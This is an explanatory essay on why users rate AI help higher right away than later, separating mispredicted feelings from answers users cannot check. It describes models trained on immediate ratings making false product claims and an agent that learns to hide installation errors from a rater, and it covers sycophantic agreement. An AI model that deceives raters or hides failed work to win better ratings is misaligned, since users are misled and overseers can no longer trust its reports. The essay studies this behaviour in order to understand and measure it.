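# Immediate ratings of AI help: telling mispredicted feelings apart from answers users cannot check

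## Why people rate AI help differently now and later

Companies that run AI assistants ask users to rate the help they get, usually right afterwards. When asked again a few days later, the same users often rate it lower. An immediate rating is a user's judgment of AI help at the end of the interaction, before they know its results. A later rating is their judgment of the same help after time has passed, after facts have come out, or both. The rating gap is the immediate rating minus the later one, so a positive gap means the help looked better at first than it did later. Two competing explanations could account for this gap, and a pair of cases shows how they differ.

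A shopper wants a television with 8K resolution. A store's chatbot tells her that two of the three sets have it. She gives the chatbot the highest rating, buys one of the two, and finds out at home that it doesn't have 8K. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *RLHS* that a model they had trained on immediate ratings made the same false claim in an experiment.

Suppose a man asks an assistant to write a message ending a relationship. The draft is accurate and well written, so he gives it a thumbs up and sends it. A week later, he feels worse about it than he expected to. Fact-checking the message beforehand would not have changed his rating, because nothing in it was false. This example is invented, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found real users who regretted sending messages that an AI had drafted.

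The shopper was wrong about a fact and the man about a feeling, but both gave high ratings at first and low ones afterwards. A company that saw only those ratings could not tell the two mistakes apart.

The gap also appears in ordinary use. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people use a browser extension for two weeks. It asked them to rate each conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini afterward, and again when an email arrived that seemed related. The study collected 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust in the answer fell in 32 pairs and rose in 8. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in 3, but of the two changes, only the one in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). The sample is tiny, and more than two thirds of the recorded conversations concerned homework. The interviews are more informative than the averages.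 Participants said they changed their minds because they had checked an answer or tried it out, rather than because of the passage of time alone. One of them, a realtor, had passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, until a colleague explained that the policy was no longer in force.

### How a rating becomes an incentive

Mistaken ratings matter mostly because developers use ratings to train models, not just to report customer satisfaction. A rating may be a thumbs up or down, a score from 1 to 5, or a choice between two answers to the same question. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

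In its classical form RLHF has three stages. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from a great mass of text, and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next they train a separate preference model, also called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Human raters cannot read every answer that training generates, and the preference model stands in for them by putting a number on any answer at all. In the last stage an algorithm adjusts the assistant, step by step, so that its answers earn higher numbers. (Some newer methods skip the separate preference model and adjust the assistant directly from the raters' choices.)

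The arithmetic of the middle stage shows which rating errors do damage. Write r(A) for the score that the preference model gives to answer A. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the chance that a rater picks A over B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training fits scores to the choices raters made, and only the difference r(A) − r(B) affects the result. Suppose a rater's opinion of an answer is the help's real worth to the user plus an error. If the error is the same for every answer, it cancels, so raters who are all one point too generous do no harm here. If some kinds of answer attract a bigger error than others, the difference in error becomes part of the scores. For example, a false "yes, this one has 8K" pleases the shopper more than an honest "none of these do", and this raises its score. The assistant can then score higher either by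 being more useful or by increasing the raters' error, and training rewards both in the same way. Liang and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

Sharma and colleagues note that developers now supplement human feedback with synthetic data generated from written specifications or constitutions, but that human feedback still plays a central role and most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Gebreegziabher and colleagues trace this short-term focus to the original design of RLHF, in which raters made rapid comparisons with little connection to any later use.

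People can like an AI less when it is more accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran the same model under different instructions and tested its truthfulness while a user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The model scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and 59.6% without special instructions. Yet in two studies with nearly 400 participants, who either discussed policy questions with the AI or got its comments on their emails, people found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. They never saw the test questions, so they may simply have disliked its manner. Some of what inflates immediate ratings may therefore be a preference for agreeable AI, which is different from both mispredicting one's feelings and being unable to check an answer.

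### Mispredicted feelings

Affective forecasting means predicting one's own future feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, point out that people are good at predicting which events will be pleasant or unpleasant, but worse at predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. The best-known error is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate both. Wilson and Gilbert add that people make this error "even when they know what the future event is likely to entail". Affective misprediction therefore differs from ordinary ignorance, because a person can understand the facts correctly and still be wrong about how they will feel.

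A classic demonstration of mispredicted feelings concerns breakups. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) asked psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never gone through a breakup also predicted how happy they would be two months after one. Their average prediction was 3.89, but the 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months reported 5.42, about the same as the 5.27 that the first group reported for their current happiness. The researchers acknowledged that this comparison is weakened by using different people, since students who imagined being left may have been compared with students who had ended the relationship themselves.

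Two mechanisms explain much of the misprediction in these studies. One is focalism, in which people picture the event but forget the other things that will occupy their attention, such as deadlines, friends and broken-down cars. The other is immune neglect, in which people fail to foresee how quickly they will explain away a bad event and make peace with it.

These findings don't carry over neatly to ratings of AI help, because the students expected too much misery, whereas the man with the breakup message expected too little. A positive rating gap requires people to be too hopeful, and the classic evidence for that is thinner. In the same study, single students predicted a happiness of 5.79 six months into a new relationship, and students in relationships reported 5.91 if the relationship was recent and 5.71 if it was older, so the forecast was about right. Assistant professors were too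 hopeful about tenure, the permanent post they win or lose after some years. They expected an average of 5.90 over the five years after winning it, but those who had won it within the past five years reported 5.24. This error of two thirds of a point is about half the size of the error over breakups.

Projection bias may fit the man's case better. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) describes it as the exaggerated belief that one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. A user who wants a blunt message at midnight assumes he will still want it in the morning.

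Researchers also dispute how large these errors are. Levine, Lench and colleagues, in a reply to Wilson and Gilbert, maintain that people forecast more accurately when asked how they will feel about a particular event, or right after it, than when asked how they will feel in general after a delay. A rating of AI help is about a particular thing, not life as a whole, so the happiness studies may overstate how much error to expect. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* goes further and calls the usual conclusion too simple, since some studies find that people underestimate their future feelings and others find that they predict them correctly.

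Still, mispredicted feelings provide a serious argument for later ratings. When users rate advice, a plan or a draft before acting on it, they are partly predicting how they will feel once they have acted. People get such predictions wrong even when they have all the facts, and Wilson and Gilbert write that people sometimes work for things that do not maximize their happiness as a result. A model trained on immediate ratings would then get better at supplying what people expect to enjoy. Users who have lived with the result for a month no longer have to predict how it will feel, so the developer should ask them then.

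The later rating has its own distortions. Wilson and Gilbert describe how people talk themselves into liking what they cannot undo, such as a sweater from a shop that takes no returns. The sender of a breakup message cannot take it back either, and may come to like it for reasons unrelated to its quality. The gap between the two ratings would then shrink even though the help was no better. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' system records both ratings without treating either as the correct one.

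### Answers that users cannot check

The rival explanation is unverifiable correctness, which means that the rater cannot tell, when rating, whether the AI's answer is accurate. This depends on the person and the moment as much as on the answer. The shopper could not see the chatbot's product data, but an engineer might have known the model number by heart, and anyone can check the answer once the set is on the wall.

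Being unable to check answers does not by itself lead users to overrate them. Users who know that one such answer in five is wrong can rate them all slightly lower. When they later learn which answers were wrong, they will raise most of their ratings slightly and lower a few a lot, so the average rating will barely change. Immediate ratings will be higher on average than later ones when users trust the answers too much. Training on immediate ratings makes this more likely because it favors answers that seem trustworthy at first sight.

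On this account, much of the rating gap reflects missing facts, and time matters mainly because people learn those facts later. The television case supports this account best. In the experiment it comes from, average satisfaction with the model trained on immediate ratings fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5 once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, without anyone having to live with a disappointing television. The realtor's outdated policy also fits this account.

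But shopping for a listed feature is a case that favors this view, because a TV either has 8K or it doesn't, and one line of text can settle the matter. Many questions people ask assistants can't be settled that way, such as how to word an apology or whether to take a job in another city. One good case does not establish that missing facts explain much of the gap across all these uses, so this remains a hypothesis. Some cases also involve both missing facts and mispredicted feelings, since Gilbert and colleagues list misconstrual, or imagining a different event from the one that happens, as one source of forecasting error.

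### Whose judgment needs correcting

In principle, telling the shopper the television's true resolution before she rates the help is a simple fix. She still wants 8K, and her own standards still decide what counts as good help. The correction only lets her apply those standards to accurate information about the television.

The man isn't missing a fact. To correct his rating, a developer has to assume that he misjudges what will satisfy him and replace his estimate with another. Sharma and colleagues give a reason to be wary of this, arguing that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, value judgments are not authentically their own, or actions conflict with their values. Their example is someone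 deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If an assistant has led her to believe falsely that the forest is degraded scrubland, telling her the truth lets her make the decision for herself again. If it has pressed her into ranking economic needs above the forest, it has distorted her values, and pressing her to reverse that ranking would repeat the harm.

Defenders of later ratings can reply that the man's rating a month later is his own, so nobody is substituting their judgment for his. That is fair if he has actually given the rating, but less convincing if a developer or a model has to predict it from how other people felt after other breakups. Even his actual rating may measure the wrong thing, because ending a relationship can hurt more than a person expected and still be what he thinks is right. If he rates the message low because the month was miserable,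 training on that rating could teach an assistant to soften the next breakup message or to talk the next user out of sending it.

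## What theory says about judging help before its results are known

The shopper and the man with the breakup message both judged the help before they knew how things would turn out. Machine-learning theorists trace mistakes in such early judgments to what the rater believes about the world, psychologists to how people imagine their own future, and economists to what a buyer can inspect.

### Same preferences, different beliefs

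Liang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, divide an encounter with an AI into two phases. The user talks with the AI up to a time k, then acts on what it said for N further steps. Only the acting phase counts toward the user's utility, meaning what the help was really worth:

U = sum, from t = k to t = k + N, of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ)

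Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what the user does then, and r is how good that moment is for the user. The symbol θ stands for the user's preferences, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later moments less weight. The value of the help is the weighted sum of how good or bad each moment after it is, judged by the user's own preferences.

Nobody can compute U when the conversation ends, because it depends on what happens next. The best anyone can do is take an average over the ways the world might be. Write EU(s, z; θ) for the utility to expect if the world is in state s and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind z, which matters because it shapes what the user goes on to do. Liang and colleagues then define two values:

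Foresight value = sum over all s of b(s | z) × EU(s, z; θ)

Hindsight value = sum over all s of P(s) × EU(s, z; θ)

The foresight value uses b(s | z), the probability the user assigns to state s after talking with the AI. The hindsight value instead uses P(s), the probability a separate model of the world assigns to s. An immediate rating reflects the foresight value, and a rating made after the user sees the outcome comes closer to the hindsight value.

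Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot's false "yes" leaves her 95% sure that the set has 8K, so the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. The set doesn't have 8K, so the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot tells her honestly that none of the sets has it, she buys nothing and both values are 0. Training on immediate ratings therefore favors the lie (0.9 versus 0), while training on hindsight favors the honest answer (0 versus −1).

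The lie works because b depends on z, and z depends on what the AI has just said, so an assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the shopper more hopeful. It can't raise the hindsight value this way if the developer keeps the conversation out of the model that simulates outcomes, because nothing the assistant tells the shopper can then change P. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate. But if the simulation overrates one brand of television, training will reward the assistant for steering shoppers toward that brand.

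Both values contain the same θ, because the shopper wants 8K before and after the purchase, and both use the same function EU. Only the probability attached to each state of the world changes, so the model has no term for mispredicted feelings. To fit the man with the breakup message into it, someone would have to let θ change after the conversation, or let the foresight value contain a wrong guess about how much a given outcome will hurt. Liang and colleagues do allow a user's internal state to include emotion, but the reward r doesn't depend on that state. In their equations, a low mood can therefore change what a user does without changing how good a given result is for him.

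A defender of the model could treat the man's future feelings as part of the world and include next week's misery in s, which would make his mistake a false belief about s like any other. The mathematics allows this, but the model would then no longer distinguish the two explanations. P would also have to contain a forecast of one man's misery, which is much harder to obtain than a television's specifications. Either way, the equations are no evidence that missing facts cause most of the rating gap, because Liang and colleagues assume this when they set up the problem.

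Their result on how far ahead a rater needs to see depends on the same assumption. They prove that when a rater compares two courses of action after seeing N steps of results, the comparison is off by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where R is the difference between the best and worst possible reward in a single step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the error is at most 9 points if the rater sees no further steps, about 3.1 after ten and about 0.4 after thirty. More hindsight therefore brings the rater closer to the truth, as long as the rater values each outcome correctly once it has happened. A rater who has talked himself into liking a message he can't take back does not meet that condition.

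### When raters see only part of the work

Like the shopper, users of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, can't see the future, and they often can't see much of what the agent has already done. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze a rater who sees only some of what the AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever piece of work seems better on average given that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the AI to maximize how good its work looks to the rater, which is the same as maximizing how good the work is only if the rater's beliefs are right.

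Their simplest example is an agent that has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. The rater reads a log of what happened. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with an extra instruction that discards any error messages. If the attempt fails and the messages are discarded, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. The payoffs below are invented to simplify the arithmetic, and the last column assumes the rater thinks there is a one-in-four chance that an empty log hides a failure.

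| What happened | What the log shows | Real worth | Worth in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success message | 6 | 6 |
| Installation failed, errors visible | Error message | −2 | −2 |
| Installation failed, errors hidden | Nothing | −4 | −1 |
| Agent skipped the installation | Nothing | 0 | −1 |

The two −1s come from the rater's uncertainty: 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 0 = −1. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed. Installing normally is really worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2, and installing with hidden errors is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1, so the honest method is better. But to the rater, hiding the errors looks worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, against 2 for the honest method, so training on this rater's choices teaches the agent to hide its errors. With these payoffs, training favors the honest method instead once the rater thinks that more than half of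 all empty logs conceal a failure. Lang and colleagues calculated the switching point for their own version of the example, and the agents they trained in simulation changed behavior exactly at that point.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the AI makes the rater overestimate its work more and scores higher as a result. They also describe how raters can underestimate the work. Some installations print nothing when they succeed, so a suspicious rater may take an empty log as a sign that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to print a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. They call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next. They prove that if training on partial views produces an AI that is worse than the best possible one, and the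 best possible one would not have received the highest ratings, then the trained AI must show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

Being unable to check an AI's work can make people rate it too low as well as too high. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the AI chooses its actions would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing anything, but they call this case unrealistic.

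A developer also can't always correct the ratings afterwards by working out what the raters believed. When the CUDA installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so the developer can't learn from the ratings how much raters would mind hidden errors. Lang and colleagues tried training that took the rater's beliefs into account in four test cases where ordinary training had failed. It found the best behavior in three, one of which they attributed to luck.

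This theory also leaves out feelings. Lang and colleagues assume a rater whose standards never change, and contrast this with other work in which a rater's choices depend on a hidden state that resembles a mood. They could have modeled such a state but chose the simpler case.

Raters' beliefs about what the AI can do can also change their choices, even when they have seen everything that happened. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who watches the car drive the cliff road safely may well prefer it because it is quicker. That preference makes sense if the driver is an expert, but it would be disastrous for a car that will copy the route imperfectly. In the paper's model, the rater scores each action by how well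 things would go if the driver they imagine took over afterwards. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by an amount δ, the trained car can lose as much as δ / (1 − γ) in expected performance, where γ is the discount factor. A small misjudgment can therefore cause a large loss when future rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. Participants chose between pairs of clips showing legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, some had watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws, and others had watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, each group had 46 people, and neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no video. The analysis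 counted only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The study is fair evidence that a rater's opinion of an AI affects how they rate its behavior, but weak evidence of how large that effect is.

The comparison between driving and advice is natural, but it is only an analogy, because these participants judged what a car might do next rather than whether a statement was true. A user who has read that an assistant passes law exams has a reason to trust its account of a workplace policy she can't check, and she may rate that account higher than the same words from a stranger.

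### How people get their own feelings wrong

Wilson and Gilbert's 2003 review gives a longer list of errors in forecasting feelings. A person imagines the coming event, works out how it makes them feel, and tries to correct for anything peculiar to the present moment. When the event arrives, other things in the person's life also affect how they feel. Different errors can occur at each step. The last column of this table applies the review's list to AI help by showing whether each error would vanish if the user learned, before rating, whether the AI's answer was right.

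| Source of error | What goes wrong | Direction | Does the truth about the answer remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconstrual | People imagine a different event from the one that happens | Too strong or too weak | Yes, if a false answer caused it |
| Framing | People dwell on what sets the options apart and ignore what they share | Usually too strong | No |
| Poor memory or wrong theories | People misremember how similar events felt, or hold false beliefs about what affects them | Too strong or too weak | No |
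| Projection bias | People read their present state into the future | Too strong or too weak | No |
| Empathy gap | Calm people can't imagine being upset or tempted, and the reverse | Too strong or too weak | No |
| Focalism | People forget what else will occupy them | Too strong | No |
| Neglect of adaptation | People don't foresee how soon they will make sense of an event and stop thinking about it | Too strong | No |

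Projection of a present state is the easiest of these to see. In one study that Wilson and Gilbert describe, hungry people expected to enjoy spaghetti with meat sauce the next morning more than people who had eaten expected to. When the researchers distracted them as they made their predictions, the hungry participants expected to enjoy it as much at breakfast as at dinner. They knew what spaghetti was and when they would be eating it, but they wrongly assumed that their appetite the next day would match their current one.

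Focalism has a known remedy, which helps to show that it is a separate error. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, asked college football fans how happy they would be in the days after a game if their team won. The fans expected to be happier than usual for three days, but the day after the win they were no happier than usual. Other fans first wrote down, hour by hour, what they would be doing on the Monday after the game, and they predicted a smaller effect. They had learned nothing new about football and had only been reminded that they would also have classes to attend and meals to eat. The same exercise might help someone who loves an AI's plan for getting up at five to write a novel.

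Neglect of adaptation matters most for the rating gap because it can make people too hopeful about something good. In one experiment, a research assistant gave students in a library a dollar coin on a card and left. Some cards had a few puzzling facts about who was giving away money. Others had the same facts as answers to the questions "Who are we?" and "Why are we doing this?", which made the gift easier to understand. Five minutes later, students with the clearer card rated their mood at 4.9 out of 9, about the same as students who had received no coin (5.1), while those with the puzzling card rated theirs at 6.7. Other students, asked to imagine getting the clearer card, had predicted 7.3. Wilson and Gilbert's explanation is that people enjoy a pleasant surprise until they have made sense of it, and that they don't foresee this.

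That is an error of more than two points, in the direction needed for a positive rating gap, even though nobody had been told anything false. A free dollar is not much like a page of advice, and five minutes is much shorter than a month. But the experiment shows how an assistant's clever answer could delight a user at first and seem ordinary soon afterwards, even if the user found no flaw in it.

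Wilson and Gilbert also warn that a forecast can change the experience it predicts. People who expect a film to be funny tend to find it funnier, but if they notice how far it falls short, they may like it less than people who expected nothing. Such effects are more likely when the same person makes the forecast just before the event. A user who has just given an answer five stars may later judge it more favorably, or be more disappointed by it.

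### Where misconstrual belongs

Misconstrual is the hardest item on the list to classify. Wilson and Gilbert's example is a woman who imagines a peaceful birth and then goes through 24 hours of labor and a Cesarean section. She mispredicted her feelings because she mispredicted the event. The shopper made the same kind of mistake when she pictured herself watching films in 8K. A psychologist could therefore classify the shopper's mistake as an affective forecasting error, while a machine-learning theorist would classify it as a false belief.

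Misconstrual fits better with unverifiable correctness, at least when the wrong picture comes from a wrong answer. The shopper knew her own tastes, and only the chatbot's claim about the television was false. A true claim would have corrected her forecast, whereas no fact about spaghetti would have helped the hungry participants. Wilson and Gilbert also separate misconstrual from the errors that interest them most. They write that it can make people expect too much feeling or too little, so it doesn't explain why people so regularly expect too much.

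If misconstrual errs in both directions, false expectations about the results of AI help should make some users too hopeful and others too gloomy. Training on immediate ratings could change this balance by favoring answers that encourage pleasing but false expectations. Overconfidence makes users easier to mislead in this way. According to Wilson and Gilbert, people know that the future is generally uncertain but still place too much trust in the particular future they imagine.

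The opposite view is also defensible. In *Miswanting*, Gilbert and Wilson (2012) define miswanting as wanting things that one will turn out not to like, and they count imagining the wrong event as a form of it. They even consider this the fundamental problem, ahead of having the wrong theory about oneself. They do distinguish the two errors. For example, if a cheeseburger arrives exactly as expected and still disappoints, the person imagined the event correctly but was wrong about themselves. Still, anyone who wants to predict whether people will be happy with their choices has good reason to study both errors. Wilson and Gilbert also say that people misjudge their feelings particularly when events unfold differently from how they imagined them.

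The opposing view is strongest when nobody has said anything false. The psychologists Woodzicka and LaFrance described a job interview to women and asked how they would react to sexually harassing questions. Most expected to feel angry, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 28% said they would confront the interviewer or leave. Other women then faced the same questions in what they believed was a real interview. They mostly felt afraid, all answered every question, and none confronted the interviewer or left. The first group knew the questions but failed to imagine what it would be like to be asked them in person, so checking the description for errors wouldn't have helped them.

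The man with the breakup message could go wrong in the same way. He might expect a sad, gracious reply but get four phone calls and a visit from her brother. The assistant made no claim about how she would respond, so her reaction doesn't show that its answer was wrong. He also didn't mispredict how he would feel about the visit, because he never considered that it might happen. He was wrong about what would happen, and some of that may be bad luck. Counting such cases under either explanation would inflate that explanation's share of the gap, so they need to be counted separately. But if the assistant had told him that she would take it well, that claim would be part of its answer, and his misplaced trust in it would count as unverifiable correctness.

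### Help that users can check before use, after use or never

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality, and help can be classified the same way. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes and wine as examples, and add ordinary goods such as petrol, whose qualities everyone already knows. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn, even after using them. Darby and Karni's typical example was repairs, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). A mechanic can replace a part that was working and return a car that runs,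 leaving the owner satisfied.

AI help comes in all three kinds.

| When users can judge it | Examples of AI help | What missing facts do to the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Before use (search) | A rewording of the user's own paragraph; a short sum; code that comes with thorough tests | Little or nothing |
| After use (experience) | A product recommendation; a recipe; directions to a trailhead | The rating changes once the user has tried the advice |
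| Never, for most users (credence) | A clause in a will; a diagnosis of a complaint that clears up by itself; advice to see a specialist "to be safe" | Both ratings may be wrong in the same way |

The same help can fall into different categories depending on the user or the moment. A lawyer can judge the clause in the will on reading it. With the television's specifications, the user could have checked the chatbot's advice before relying on it, which would have made the advice a search good.

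If a user could check everything in an answer but rates it lower a week later, missing facts are probably not the reason. Suppose a man asks an assistant to polish a wedding speech, reads every word, loves it, and finds it pompous a week later. His taste or mood has changed, or he is no longer dazzled. Gaps between immediate and later ratings of this kind of help are the best place to look for mispredicted feelings.

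Experience goods are harder to interpret because using one reveals both whether it was faulty and whether it suits the user's taste. A cake made from an AI's recipe might collapse because the assistant got the amount of baking powder wrong, or it might turn out as described but be too sweet for the person who baked it. Either way, the second rating is lower. Theories of credence goods offer little help here because most set aside differences in taste and focus on whether the expert is honest.

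Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model a market in which customers lack the expertise to judge what service they need, either before or after they get it. They prove that such a market has no equilibrium without fraud, so competition alone doesn't keep sellers honest. The result doesn't carry over directly to AI assistants, because the sellers in the model profit from unnecessary work and an assistant doesn't bill for each piece of work. But an assistant trained on ratings is rewarded for whatever pleases the rater, and users who can't check an answer even afterwards may never have a bad experience that would lower their opinion of a pleasing but false one.

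The gap between a user's immediate and later ratings can miss the worst mistakes. If an assistant drafts a will with an invalid clause about the user's house, she may give it five stars that afternoon and five stars again a year later. The gap is zero because she doesn't know about the mistake, which her heirs will discover after she dies.

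## How to measure the two causes separately

A researcher can separate the two causes by independently varying what raters know about an answer and how long they wait before rating it. The woman whose will was invalid would lower her rating at once if a lawyer told her about the clause, whereas the man with the wedding speech lowered his after a week without being told anything new.

### Dividing the gap

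Suppose people ask an assistant where their surnames come from. Each gets a confident paragraph about a medieval trade or village and rates it from 1 to 5. Few will ever find out whether the story is true, but a researcher with access to parish records can. The example and its numbers are invented.

| | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the user's mind (b) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
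| True chance (p) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Feeling the user forecasts (f) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Feeling the user has later (u) | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Users are 90% sure of these answers, but only 60% of the answers are right. Users overestimate how long a true story will delight them, because the novelty wears off. They also expect a false story to annoy them only mildly, but it bothers them more because they have repeated it to their family by the time they learn the truth.

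Write E_b[f] for the average forecast feeling, weighted by what users believe, and E_p[u] for the average later feeling, weighted by the true chances. If users rate an answer by how satisfied they expect to be with it, then:

Immediate rating = E_b[f] = 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 4.30

Later rating = E_p[u] = 0.6 × 4.0 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 3.00

The rating gap is 1.30. To divide it, imagine users who learn the truth immediately but still misjudge how they will feel about it. Their average rating is E_p[f] = 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 3.70. Subtracting this number and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged but splits it in two:

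E_b[f] − E_p[u] = (E_b[f] − E_p[f]) + (E_p[f] − E_p[u])

1.30 = 0.60 + 0.70

The first bracket is the factual part. Only the probabilities change in it, so it measures the effect of not knowing whether the answer was right. The second bracket is the feelings part, because the probabilities stay at their true values and only the feelings change.

The factual part also equals (b − p) multiplied by the difference between the two forecast feelings, here 0.3 × 2.0. It is zero if users trust the answers exactly as much as they should, and negative if they trust them too little. It is also zero if they don't care whether the answer is true, as might happen with a bedtime story.

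The feelings part can also be negative, and the two parts can then cancel. For example, if users are more forgiving than they expected and later rate right answers 4.8 and wrong ones 3.6, their later rating averages 4.32, which leaves almost no gap. The factual part is still 0.60, but a feelings part of −0.62 offsets it. A company that saw nearly equal ratings at both times would wrongly conclude that its users had judged the answers well.

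### Why the order matters

The calculation above corrected the facts first and the feelings second. It is equally valid to correct the feelings first, starting with users who know how they will feel but still trust the answers too much. Their average rating is E_b[u] = 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 3.75. The feelings part is then 4.30 − 3.75 = 0.55, and the factual part is 3.75 − 3.00 = 0.75.

The two orders give results that differ by 0.15 because the two mistakes make each other worse. Users expect a wrong answer to leave them 2.0 points less satisfied than a right one, but the real difference is 2.5. The extra 0.5 points matter for the 30% of answers that users wrongly trust, and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. This interaction would disappear if users knew either which answers were wrong or how much a wrong answer would bother them, so it cannot be assigned to either cause alone.

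One solution is to report it separately, as 0.60 for facts, 0.55 for feelings and 0.15 for the combination. Another is to average the two orders, which gives 0.675 for facts and 0.625 for feelings. With two causes, this average equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what several players produce together. In this example, the choice changes which cause looks bigger, because feelings are larger in one order while facts are larger in the other and in the average. Any claim that one cause accounts for "most" of a gap should therefore state the order, at least when the two are this close.

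A developer considering a particular change can use the number for that change instead of the average. The number is 0.60 for telling raters the truth while still collecting their ratings immediately, and 0.75 for telling them the truth when the developer already waits a month for ratings.

### Four groups of raters

The four averages correspond to four groups in an experiment. A researcher assigns users to them at random:

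| | No reveal | Reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rate now | 4.30 | 3.70 |
| Rate later | 3.75 | 3.00 |

The top-left group gives immediate ratings, and the other three give later ratings. Comparing groups across a row gives the factual part (0.60 or 0.75), and comparing them down a column gives the feelings part (0.55 or 0.70). There is no need to ask users what they believe or expect, because the ratings already reflect it.

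This works only if the reveal changes only what people believe and waiting changes only how they feel. The second condition often fails. Surnames suit the experiment because users won't learn the truth while they wait, but a shopper who takes her television home will soon see its resolution. If every user found out unaided, the group without a reveal would also give 3.00 later, and a researcher using the left column would attribute the whole 1.30 to feelings. The right column would still give the correct 0.70, since everyone in it knows the truth. For help that users can judge once they have used it, a researcher should therefore use the right column to measure the feelings part.

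In the bottom-right group, an early reveal changes what happens to the user as well as what he knows, because a user who hears on the first day that the story is false won't repeat it to his family. A reveal just before the later rating avoids this but gives him no time to get used to the news.

The method also assumes that a user's rating averages the ratings they would give a right and a wrong answer, weighted by how likely they think each is. A user who is 90% sure may instead treat the answer as right and give it 4.5. The top-left cell would then be 4.50 and the factual part 0.80. The extra 0.20 comes from rounding a probability up to certainty, which is still a mistake about facts but not the same as being too sure. Ratings can also reflect things other than correctness, such as the agreeable manner that Naveed and Fain's participants preferred. If users like that manner less as time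 passes, the feelings part will include the change.

The experiment needs many people to measure the interaction. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, an 80% chance of detecting a factual part of 0.60 at the usual 5% threshold requires about 63 people per group, while detecting an interaction of 0.15 with the same probability requires about 2,000. Most studies could measure the two parts fairly well but would have to treat the interaction as unknown.

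No published study of AI help appears to have run all four groups. Existing studies vary one factor and hold the other fixed or leave it uncontrolled. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave some participants the correct answer after each conversation with an AI and withheld it from others, but collected everyone's opinion of the AI at the end of the same session. Liang and colleagues also gave shoppers the facts without a delay. Gebreegziabher and colleagues waited before collecting later ratings, but some participants had tested the answers by then, so those ratings mix the bottom two cells.

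### Cheaper tests

A researcher who can't run four groups can ask users for the missing numbers. Right after the conversation, each user states how likely the answer is to be right and how they would rate the help if the answer proved right or wrong. An expert then checks the answers to find p, the share that are right, and each user rates the help again once they know whether their answer was right.

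The three numbers can be checked against the immediate rating, which they should predict. A user who says 90%, 4.5 and 2.5 should give a rating of about 4.3 (0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 2.5). If she gives 5, her rating reflects something other than expected satisfaction, such as politeness or the assistant's charm. The researcher should do this calculation for each person before averaging, because multiplying the group's average trust by its average feelings gives the wrong result if the people who trust an answer most would also mind an error most.

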